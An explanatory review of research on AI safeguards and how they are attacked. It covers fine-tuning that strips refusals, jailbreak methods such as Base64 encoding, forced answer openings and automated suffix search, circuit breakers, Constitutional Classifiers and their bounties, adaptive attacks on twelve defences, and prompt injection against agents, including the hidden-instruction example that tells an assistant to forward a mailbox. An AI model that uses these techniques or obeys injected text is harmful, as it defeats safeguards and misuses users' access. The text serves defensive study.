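In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, to comply with harmful requests. This took only ten examples and cost less than 20 cents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the model's refusals somewhat, so a customer could damage the safeguards without meaning to.

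Refusals are easy to remove because refusal training leaves most of the model's knowledge in place, so a few examples of answering are enough to teach it to stop declining. Researchers therefore tried to make the safeguard itself resist retraining. TAR, a method that Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the model's parameters so that the simulated attack fails. It applies the min-max idea behind adversarial training to changes in the model rather than in an image.

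In its original tests, TAR resisted hundreds of steps of retraining, each step being one adjustment of the parameters. Outside evaluations, however, found that it struggled against fine-tuning attacks, made the model write badly and harmed abilities unrelated to the safeguard, according to the summary in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues also write that attackers could consistently undo tamper-resistant methods in general within several hundred steps, and often fewer.

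### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The researchers' own approach was to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They focused on biology relevant to weapons, and used harmless but related questions in place of the dangerous details. They flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a technical list. In one version, they removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the collection. In another, they used a small classifier during the final part of training to identify the harmless documents among those flagged, and put them back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

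The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the biology questions and about as well on other subjects. The researchers attacked the filtered models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models still resisted the attack after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

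The difference between filtering and circuit breaking was even clearer after retraining on harmless text. Circuit breaking trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material. A round of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but taught the filtered models nothing about the biology removed from their training data.

The protection is modest in absolute terms. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two powerful chips, and a determined attacker could afford many times that. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training material may be harder to get than computing time. The harmless collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection would require rarer expertise. This argument is reasonable, but they do not know how much material an attacker would need.

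A filtered model can still use knowledge supplied in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that someone outside the field could answer easily with a particular scientific abstract but hardly at all without it. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models did well. This matters for agents, which can search the web for information they weren't trained on, although a person who can find the right passage may not need a model to read it. Circuit breaking made it harder for the model to use the passage, and combining it with filtering worked better than either safeguard alone against several attacks. None of the models withstood an attacker who both retrained them and supplied the passage.

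The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could leave sensitive biology out of the model and connect the model to a restricted library only for trusted customers. A vaccine researcher could then get full answers that would be unavailable to an anonymous user.

Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for shaping its behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to push into misbehaving, perhaps because a model needs to have seen some abuse to recognise and refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise technical knowledge is different because it comes from a small number of documents. Their tests covered only one subject, mostly through multiple-choice questions, and the models were too weak to give anyone much practical help.

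Documents on a dangerous subject are easier to filter out than poisoned documents. They use the subject's vocabulary, so a developer can find most of them with a word list, though this also removes many harmless documents. A poisoned document can be about anything. Missing some poisoned documents can also do more damage. If a topic filter misses 250 documents among tens of thousands, the model learns only a little about the subject, but 250 poisoned documents can be enough to create a backdoor.

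By 2026 researchers still disagreed about how to test these safeguards. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that studies of tamper resistance are hard to compare because they use different attacks, measures and assumptions about the attacker. It tests 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that attackers could extract harmful knowledge from protected models by simpler means, without retraining them, which tests based on retraining had missed. The safeguards did make the models safer initially, but the models still held the harmful knowledge from pre-training. The paper proposes a training method that also resists some of these simpler attacks, and recommends that future tests include both retraining and simpler attacks.

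## Laboratory tests of safeguards against jailbreaks

Someone who can only type into a chat window can't retrain the model, so they have to find words that get past its refusals. Developers teach refusal during fine-tuning, largely through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* explains that developers typically show the model thousands of requests it should decline, and it learns to recognise similar ones.

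### Why trained refusals fail

This training works fairly well on plainly worded requests. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered requests for forbidden content 82 per cent less often than GPT-3.5. But users kept finding jailbreaks, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced them in *Jailbroken* to two weaknesses in how developers train chatbots.

Some jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the aims of a chatbot's training. Pre-training teaches the model to continue text plausibly, and fine-tuning teaches it both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction about the style of the answer, such as to begin with a cheerful phrase. The model has learned to follow instructions like this, and once it has written the phrase, a refusal is an unlikely continuation. When Wei and colleagues replaced the phrase with a plain greeting, GPT-4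 no longer gave the harmful answers, which suggests that the attack depended on the wording of the opening.

The other weakness is that a model understands far more kinds of input than its safety training covers. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had learned Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, from internet text. Their refusal training probably contained few requests in Base64, so they could read an encoded request without having been trained to decline it. Poetry can have a similar effect. The Spokesman-Review reports that Italian researchers used verse to get past the safeguards of 31 AI systems.

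Wei and colleagues built new attacks from these two ideas. The attacks succeeded on more than 96 per cent of the harmful prompts tested, including all 32 taken or adapted from the developers' own safety tests. The researchers counted any answer that addressed the request, without checking its accuracy, so the success rate measures how often refusal failed but not how much an attacker would have gained.

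Researchers still use this explanation, though it remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it prominent but says the reasons for such failures are not understood well enough. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses it to argue that a model may resist each of several techniques alone but fail when an attacker combines them.

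If the explanation is right, making models larger won't solve the problem, because the aims will still conflict and a more capable model will understand more kinds of input that its refusal training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The theorem about weak external filters suggests something similar.

Some requests would be hard to judge even with perfect training. Researchers at the security company LayerX found in 2026 that Claude would attack a computer network if the user claimed to be testing the network's defences. Security staff make the same request honestly, and a model that refused everyone could not help them with this work.

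### Two defences inside the model

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks. Their program added a string of tokens to a harmful request, then used gradients to find replacement tokens that made the model more likely to comply. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that strings developed only on open-weight models also worked on closed ones. The search was slow because a program can't change a word slightly, the way it can change a pixel. Finding a 20-token string took 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries in total.

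Researchers then used the same search for adversarial training. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced R2D2, which maintains a pool of attack strings and keeps improving them against the model as it trains. One part of the loss pushes the model away from the harmful answer that the attack is meant to produce, and another pushes it towards a fixed refusal.

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) later presented a defence that does not depend on knowing the attack. They reasoned that attackers can word a request in endless ways, but the harmful answers they want are easier to define. Each layer of a model turns every token it processes into a list of numbers, called a representation. Circuit breaking changes the representations that lead to harmful answers.

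The method starts with two collections of text, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations. Let r be a representation in the original model and r′ the corresponding one in the model under training. For harmful text, training minimises

max(0, cos(r, r′))

where the cosine is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For ordinary text, it minimises the distance ‖r − r′‖, which keeps the model's normal behaviour in place. The first loss dominates at the start, and by the end the two have equal weight. When the finished model begins a harmful answer, its processing veers off and the text tends to break down. For models that already refused well, the researchers left out the harmful requests and trained on the answers alone, since a request would mostly have produced a refusal.

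They compared the defences on two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The figures are attack success rates.

| Test | Mistral, refusal training | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral, circuit breakers | Llama, refusal training | Llama, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Automated suffix search | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
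| Another model rewords the request | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

R2D2 did best against the suffix search used in its training and gave little protection when another model reworded the request. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found the same pattern. R2D2 cut the average attack success rate on three small models from 58 to 10 per cent, but hardly affected an attack that builds up to the harmful request over several messages. Zou and colleagues do not claim that circuit breakers protect against this kind of attack.

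R2D2 also scored 6.00 on a test of conversation, compared with 7.60 for the ordinary Mistral model. R2D2 had gone through a simpler kind of fine-tuning, which may explain part of the gap. Circuit breakers barely lowered scores on tests of ability, but those tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. With circuit breakers, Llama refused 6.2 per cent of real users' harmless requests, up from 2.2 per cent without them.

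The good results for circuit breakers did not last. Zou and colleagues had tested them against a range of strong attacks, including some that manipulate the model's internal numbers. Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported a 100 per cent success rate after a few simple changes to one of these attacks. A chatbot's user could not carry out that attack, because it feeds the model numbers that match no real words, but researchers later achieved the same rate with text alone.

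Newer methods of adversarial training need less computing. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) replaces the slow search over words with small changes to the numbers that represent them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) looks for attacks in the model's internal activity, and in one comparison it matched or beat R2D2 on nearly every measure with about a thirty-sixth of the computing time. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a model may never become completely robust to jailbreaks, however much it is trained.

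### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used separate classifiers to guard its model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained them from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. The list needs to include permitted content to limit how much harmless chemistry the classifiers block.

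A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category on the list and answers them. Other programs translate and paraphrase these examples, rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks and generate new attacks. The researchers add harmless requests written by contractors and train the classifiers on all of these examples. If a new danger emerges, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

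One classifier screens the user's input. It also blocks attempts to agree with the model on a code that would make the answer unreadable on its own. Glukhov and colleagues based their argument about filters that see only answers on this trick. A second classifier screens the answer as the model produces it. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if that probability exceeds a threshold.

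Let pₜ be that estimate after t tokens. Early in training, the loss compares each pₜ with the label for the whole answer (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). It then gradually shifts to comparing the label with the highest estimate so far, max(p₁, …, pₜ). This matches real use, where a single estimate above the threshold permanently stops the answer.

The main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks. Someone without expertise who wants to make a weapon needs correct, detailed answers to many questions and can't easily spot a wrong one. The best rate of detailed answers any participant achieved in Anthropic's bounty was 60 per cent. At that rate, an attacker would have only a 0.6 per cent chance of getting detailed answers at ten steps in a row, if the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak makes success much more likely because it works at nearly every step.

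### The bounty and the public challenge

Anthropic offered a bounty of up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that could get a protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. Of the 405 people it invited, 183 actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent about 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range from 3,242 to 7,417. An automated grader compared the answers participants obtained with those of a model without safeguards.

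None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of the unprotected model. Nine answered more than six questions at that level. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five.

The programmer Simon Willison regretted that Anthropic had asked only for a universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a subject, so it need not work on all ten. By that definition, the best of the nine reports may have come close. But many answers scored highly because of how they were graded. Participants had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or produced an answer so long that it happened to contain many of the expected details.

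The bounty also revealed an ordinary software fault that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. An early report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the system had sent participants up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer.

The prototype's more serious limitation was that it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers on many more harmless examples, this time covering only chemical weapons. In a test on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

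The new classifiers increased computation by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was too few to be statistically significant. The increase in refusals was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers refused more traffic, about 1.74 per cent, when the researchers applied the improved method to the bounty's rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

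The 10,000 prompts were a fixed set, so Anthropic also ran a week-long public test in February 2025, using questions about chemical weapons. In that test, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

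The challenge made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants learned at once from the grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who repeatedly triggered them and closed the gaps those people found.

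### Cheaper screening in 2026

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from two weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a long, innocent-looking document and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals "food flavorings", so that a classifier that checked only the answer didn't flag it.

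Disguises of this kind can make a model less capable. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 per cent normally, but 49 per cent under one such attack and 32.3 per cent under another. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggested that someone could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability even less.

To fix this, the researchers used an "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. It needed 50 per cent more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers, so they put a smaller classifier in front of it. The smaller classifier could flag exchanges on weaker evidence, because it passed them to the larger one instead of refusing them. About 10 per cent of traffic reached the larger classifier.

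The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which reuses numbers that Claude has already computed while writing its answer. If a is the list of these numbers, the probe calculates

p = σ(w·a + b)

where w and b come from training and σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so one odd word does not trigger it. It sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight.

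Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computation compared with the old design | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
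| Exchange classifier | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and easy to verify. Anthropic says the final system adds about 1 per cent to the computation needed. The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the old design and one in 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four, so chance could explain the difference.

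Anthropic also describes the refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent fall from the original 0.38 per cent. But the researchers' later version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so most of the fall probably came from changes other than the new design, such as better training data or different thresholds.

No participant in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the final system, although experts outside the bounty had used automated tools and considerable effort to break the version with a small classifier in front. Later in 2026, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reported that automated attacks could bypass Constitutional Classifiers, in some cases with little loss of the model's ability.

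### Rare attacks and harmless users

Harmful requests are rare, so even a classifier with a false refusal rate of a fraction of a per cent can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If a service receives 100 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones blocks 950. With a false refusal rate of 0.4 per cent, it also blocks about 400,000 harmless requests, or roughly 420 for every harmful one blocked. A rate of 0.05 per cent reduces this to about 50,000, or 53 for every harmful one blocked.

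Even with the better classifier, fewer than 2 per cent of blocked requests are harmful. One blocked request is therefore weak evidence against a customer, and the company would wrong many people if it closed accounts on that basis. The harmless requests the classifier blocks will come disproportionately from chemists, doctors and students, whose questions look most like the forbidden ones.

Repeated blocks are better evidence of a jailbreak attempt than a single block. If a harmless user makes 100 requests and each has an independent 0.05 per cent chance of a false refusal, the chance of three or more false refusals is about two in 100,000. Someone experimenting with jailbreaks may set off the classifier dozens of times. But a toxicologist might too, because one person's questions tend to be similar, so a human reviewer would still need to check the requests before the company closes an account.

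### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Many published defences for language models had reported attack success rates near zero. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve of them, some meant to protect against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection.

In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes inputs, scores how well each one works and uses the best to propose better ones. The attacks fall into four families. The first uses gradients to guide changes to the inputs. The second uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks. The third uses evolutionary search, in which a language model keeps altering the most promising attempts. In the fourth, people devise the inputs. The team used the methods it thought most likely to work against each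 defence.

| Defence | Idea | Result of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective instruction that a program has optimised | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts the representations behind harmful answers | 100% |
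| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether outside text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |
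| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

More than 500 people also took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. They attacked agents in 40 challenges and could watch each agent's reasoning and actions. Together they beat every challenge, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases on the selection it attempted. The comparison favours people, because a challenge counted as beaten if any one of several hundred entrants succeeded, but it shows that automated attacks still missed weaknesses that people could find.

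The original tests were misleading because most used lists of attacks that had worked on earlier systems. MetaSecAlign let through only 2 per cent of the attacks on one such list. Its designers, like many others, had trained their model on examples of known attacks, so a test with similar attacks mostly measured how well it had learned those examples. Other designers used automated searches for attacks, but generally took them unchanged from earlier work and gave them little computing time. Both mistakes were already known from earlier work on defences for image classifiers.

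Many known prompt injections openly tell the model to disregard its instructions, which a classifier can learn to spot. The new attacks that got past detectors often presented the malicious action as a routine step needed to finish the user's own task, an approach missing from the lists of known attacks. Such text resembles ordinary office mail, so a filter strict enough to catch it would also block many genuine messages.

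Automated graders are another source of error. They are models too, so an attack that achieves nothing may still fool them into grading it as successful. The researchers therefore manually checked the attacks that were graded as successful.

### The cost of beating a whole service

The twelve failures are strong evidence that a low score on a static test is a poor guide to how a defense will fare against a skilled attacker, but weaker evidence of how hard a commercial chatbot would be to attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives the attacker ample computing power, because its aim is "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense". In the reinforcement learning attacks, the attacking model had 32 sessions of five attempts against each target and learned from the results. In the attacks on detectors, the search had access to the detector's confidence score, which a company would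 normally keep secret.

The experiments also tested each defence on its own. The researchers add that their attacks still worked against several guardrails combined, which is evidence against the idea that adding similar filters helps. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss only one in 1,000 if their failures were independent. Cunningham and colleagues found that the mistakes of their probe and external classifier were less alike than those of two external classifiers, so combining different kinds of detector may come closer to the benefit of independent layers.

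In Anthropic's tests, participants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question despite the older classifiers, and they reported spending an average of 27 hours on each. They found one such jailbreak against the exchange classifier after 100 hours, but a single case proves little. The participants also did not risk losing their accounts, whereas companies monitor real customers and ban those who break the rules. An automated attack that needs thousands of attempts would be conspicuous if they all came from one account.

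A determined attacker can spread jailbreak attempts over many accounts. Experts told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, that monitoring has limits because companies must watch an enormous volume of activity and are reluctant to bar legitimate users. An attacker may also avoid the service and modify an open-weight model so that it no longer refuses requests. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the Times that this had been very complicated a year earlier but that people could now do it from a phone.

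## Protecting AI agents from prompt injection

Someone attempting a jailbreak has to use the company's service, so the company can watch their account and close it. An attacker who uses prompt injection may not need an account. They send an email or edit a web page, wait for an agent to read it, and let the agent misuse the victim's access.

### Why outside text can act as a command

When the office assistant reads an email, its model receives the company's rules (r), the user's request (u) and the outside text (d) as one sequence of tokens. It then calculates

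P(next token | r, u, d)

and writes a likely continuation. Every token can affect the result, whoever wrote it. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how to treat them. Fine-tuning has also taught it to follow instructions, and an instruction in a stranger's email can look exactly like one from the user.

A summary of the email should depend on d, but the decision to forward the mailbox should depend only on r and u. The model produces both in the same way, and nothing in the calculation prevents d from affecting the decision.

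In databases, the equivalent weakness is SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Developers fixed it with parameterised queries, in which the database works out the structure of the command before inserting the user's text, so the text cannot change that structure. The fix relies on SQL's strict grammar, which ordinary language lacks. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's NCSC in December 2025, explains that a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions.

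A hijacked model without tools can only write something wrong or harmful. A hijacked agent can also write commands, such as one to send a file, and ordinary software then carries them out with the user's permissions. To steal information this way, an attacker needs the agent to read their text, access private data and send something out. The last step can be hard to notice. For example, an agent that can open web pages can reveal a user's name by including it in the address of a page on the attacker's site.

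### The first systematic account

In *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first systematic account of these attacks. They built mock assistants on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model that could search the web, handle email, look up contacts and store notes. They also tested Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in a user's browser, by hiding instructions on a page where visitors wouldn't see them.

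In one test, the hidden text told Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher played a journalist who had only asked about the weather. The chatbot steered the conversation to the user's work, asked whether they wrote under their own name, and later offered a link that contained the name. The researchers had not specified any of these steps.

A mock email assistant forwarded a malicious message to its user's contacts. Another assistant saved the malicious instructions in its notes and followed them again when it read the notes in a later session. Other attacks stole nothing and required no tool beyond search, such as those that made Bing Chat misreport its search results. Bing Chat also accepted hidden instructions of a kind that it blocked when users typed them.

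In these demonstrations, the mock tools returned content that the researchers had prepared. The demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible, but not how often they would succeed.

### A benchmark for agents

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for testing AI agents against prompt injection. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a workplace chat service, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has several attacker goals, such as getting the agent to send a security code to a stranger. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases.

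After each test, a program checks the simulated mailbox or bank account to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the injected text might fool it too. They report how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker succeeds.

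GPT-4o completed 69 per cent of the tasks without an attack and 50 per cent under attack. The attacker succeeded in 47.7 per cent of cases in one comparison and 57.7 per cent in another. More capable models were often easier to exploit, partly because weak ones could not carry out the attacker's task either. Command R+, for example, completed a quarter of the user tasks and achieved the attacker's goal in 1 per cent of cases.

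### Marking outside text and repeating the request

The cheapest defences change only the prompt. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested three ways of marking outside text:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. An attacker who learns the symbols can add a false ending.
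- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so that the mark runs through the whole document.
- Encoding converts the text into a code such as Base64, which the model must decode as it works.

Hines and colleagues tested three methods on 1,000 documents containing hidden instructions to reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate, datamarking reduced it from about 50 per cent to 3.1 per cent, and encoding reduced it to zero when the task was to summarise. But GPT-3.5 often decoded the text badly, so the researchers recommend encoding only for more capable models.

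Google tried a similar method on emails for its Gemini models, inserting a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the malicious instruction. This made the model less likely to recognise the instruction, but did not necessarily help it identify its source as untrusted.

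Another simple defence repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text, so that the most recent instruction comes from the user. In AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate to 27.8 per cent. It also raised the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 69 to 85.5 per cent, probably because it kept the agent focused on the request. Debenedetti and colleagues expected an attacker to get round it by telling the model to ignore later instructions. Marking outside text and repeating the request were among the defences that failed in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

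### Training the model to rank its instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, tried to train models to rank instructions by their source. The developer's instructions come first, the user's second, and text from web pages and other tools last. A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car company's sales chatbot should reply in Spanish if a customer asks, but should refuse to sell a car for a dollar.

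For compatible instructions, the OpenAI researchers split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come at the top rank. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had not seen the lower-ranked text.

To make training examples for web browsing, the researchers rewarded one model for planting instructions in search results that misled another. They then trained the misled model to give its original answer despite the planted text. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as one to ignore, so this version of the method does not settle what an assistant should do when its user says "do whatever Anna asks in her email".

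The training made GPT-3.5 Turbo up to 63 per cent more robust in the main tests. It also improved resistance to attacks left out of training, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than a browser. However, the model refused more harmless requests on two tests designed to provoke such refusals. Wallace and colleagues concede that the model probably remained vulnerable to powerful attacks.

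Later results support that caution. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank instructions. Existing attacks, not tailored to the defence, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two test sets, where 1 means complete success. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a five-level hierarchy and a training method that penalises serious violations more heavily.

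### Training on separated inputs

StruQ, which Sizhe Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, separates the developer's instruction from outside text more strictly. A program puts each in its own slot, marks the boundary with reserved tokens, and deletes any copies of those tokens from the outside text so an attacker can't forge the boundary. The researchers then plant extra instructions in the outside text of ordinary training examples and fine-tune the model to answer only the developer's instruction.

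SecAlign, by some of the same researchers, trains a model on pairs of answers to inputs that contain a planted instruction. One answer in each pair does what the developer asked, and the other obeys the attacker. Training raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second, so the model learns to avoid bad answers as well as to imitate good ones.

StruQ's filter creates a real boundary in the software, but the model has only been trained to follow it, and an attacker can search for text that overcomes this training. Narisetty and colleagues report that gradient-based attacks on StruQ had success rates of about 1.00 on one test set and between 0.80 and 1.00 on another. Against SecAlign, the rates were 0.88 and 0.46. In the original evaluations of both defences, the reported rates were near zero.

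### Planning before reading

Another approach assumes that outside text will sometimes take control of the model, and limits what the agent can do when that happens. In its simplest form, the agent chooses the tools for a task before it reads anything from outside, and the software disables the rest. For example, an agent asked to summarise emails gets the tool for reading them but not the one for sending them.

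This reduced the attack success rate in AgentDojo to 7.5 per cent. It cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17 per cent of the test cases. It also fails when the agent must read something before it can tell which tools it needs.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a version of the rebuilt office assistant in which a "privileged" model has the tools and a "quarantined" model reads outside text. This version is more flexible because the quarantined model's results are not limited to a few fixed fields. The quarantined model stores them under labels such as "email summary 1", which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading the contents.

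Separating the two models stops an email from adding an action to the plan, but an attacker can still corrupt the information an action uses. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in some meeting notes. If an attacker has altered the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document there. The separation does not prevent this theft because sending the document is the action the user requested.

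### How CaMeL handles a changed recipient

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, adds a way to track information. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program and records where each value came from. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the design with a program much like the one below.

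Suppose a user asks the office assistant: "Forward contract.pdf to Anna. Her new address is in the latest email about the contract." Anna has sent her address, but an outsider has since sent a message about the contract with a different one. The outsider's message also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes:

```
email = find_latest_email("contract")
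address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Anna's address", email)
file = get_file("contract.pdf")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=file)
```

The interpreter runs the first line, finds the outsider's message and labels it as coming from outside. The quarantined model reads the message and returns the outsider's address. The address passes a check that it is a valid email address, and the interpreter labels it as coming from outside too, because it came from the message. The instruction to forward the mailbox has no effect because the program has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one.

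The interpreter then fetches the contract, whose label lists the people allowed to read it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) calls these two kinds of label "Sources" and "Readers". Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule the company wrote for the email tool. The rule might allow a message if the user typed the recipient's address or the recipient is already allowed to read the attachment. A message to the outsider meets neither condition, so the interpreter blocks it or asks the user to approve it.

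The interpreter would also block Anna's genuine new address, because it came from an email too. The interpreter tracks where an address came from but not whose it is, so the user still has to check. If the user had typed Anna's address in the request, the outsider's message could not have changed the recipient.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to prevent succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which would nearly triple the cost of running the model.

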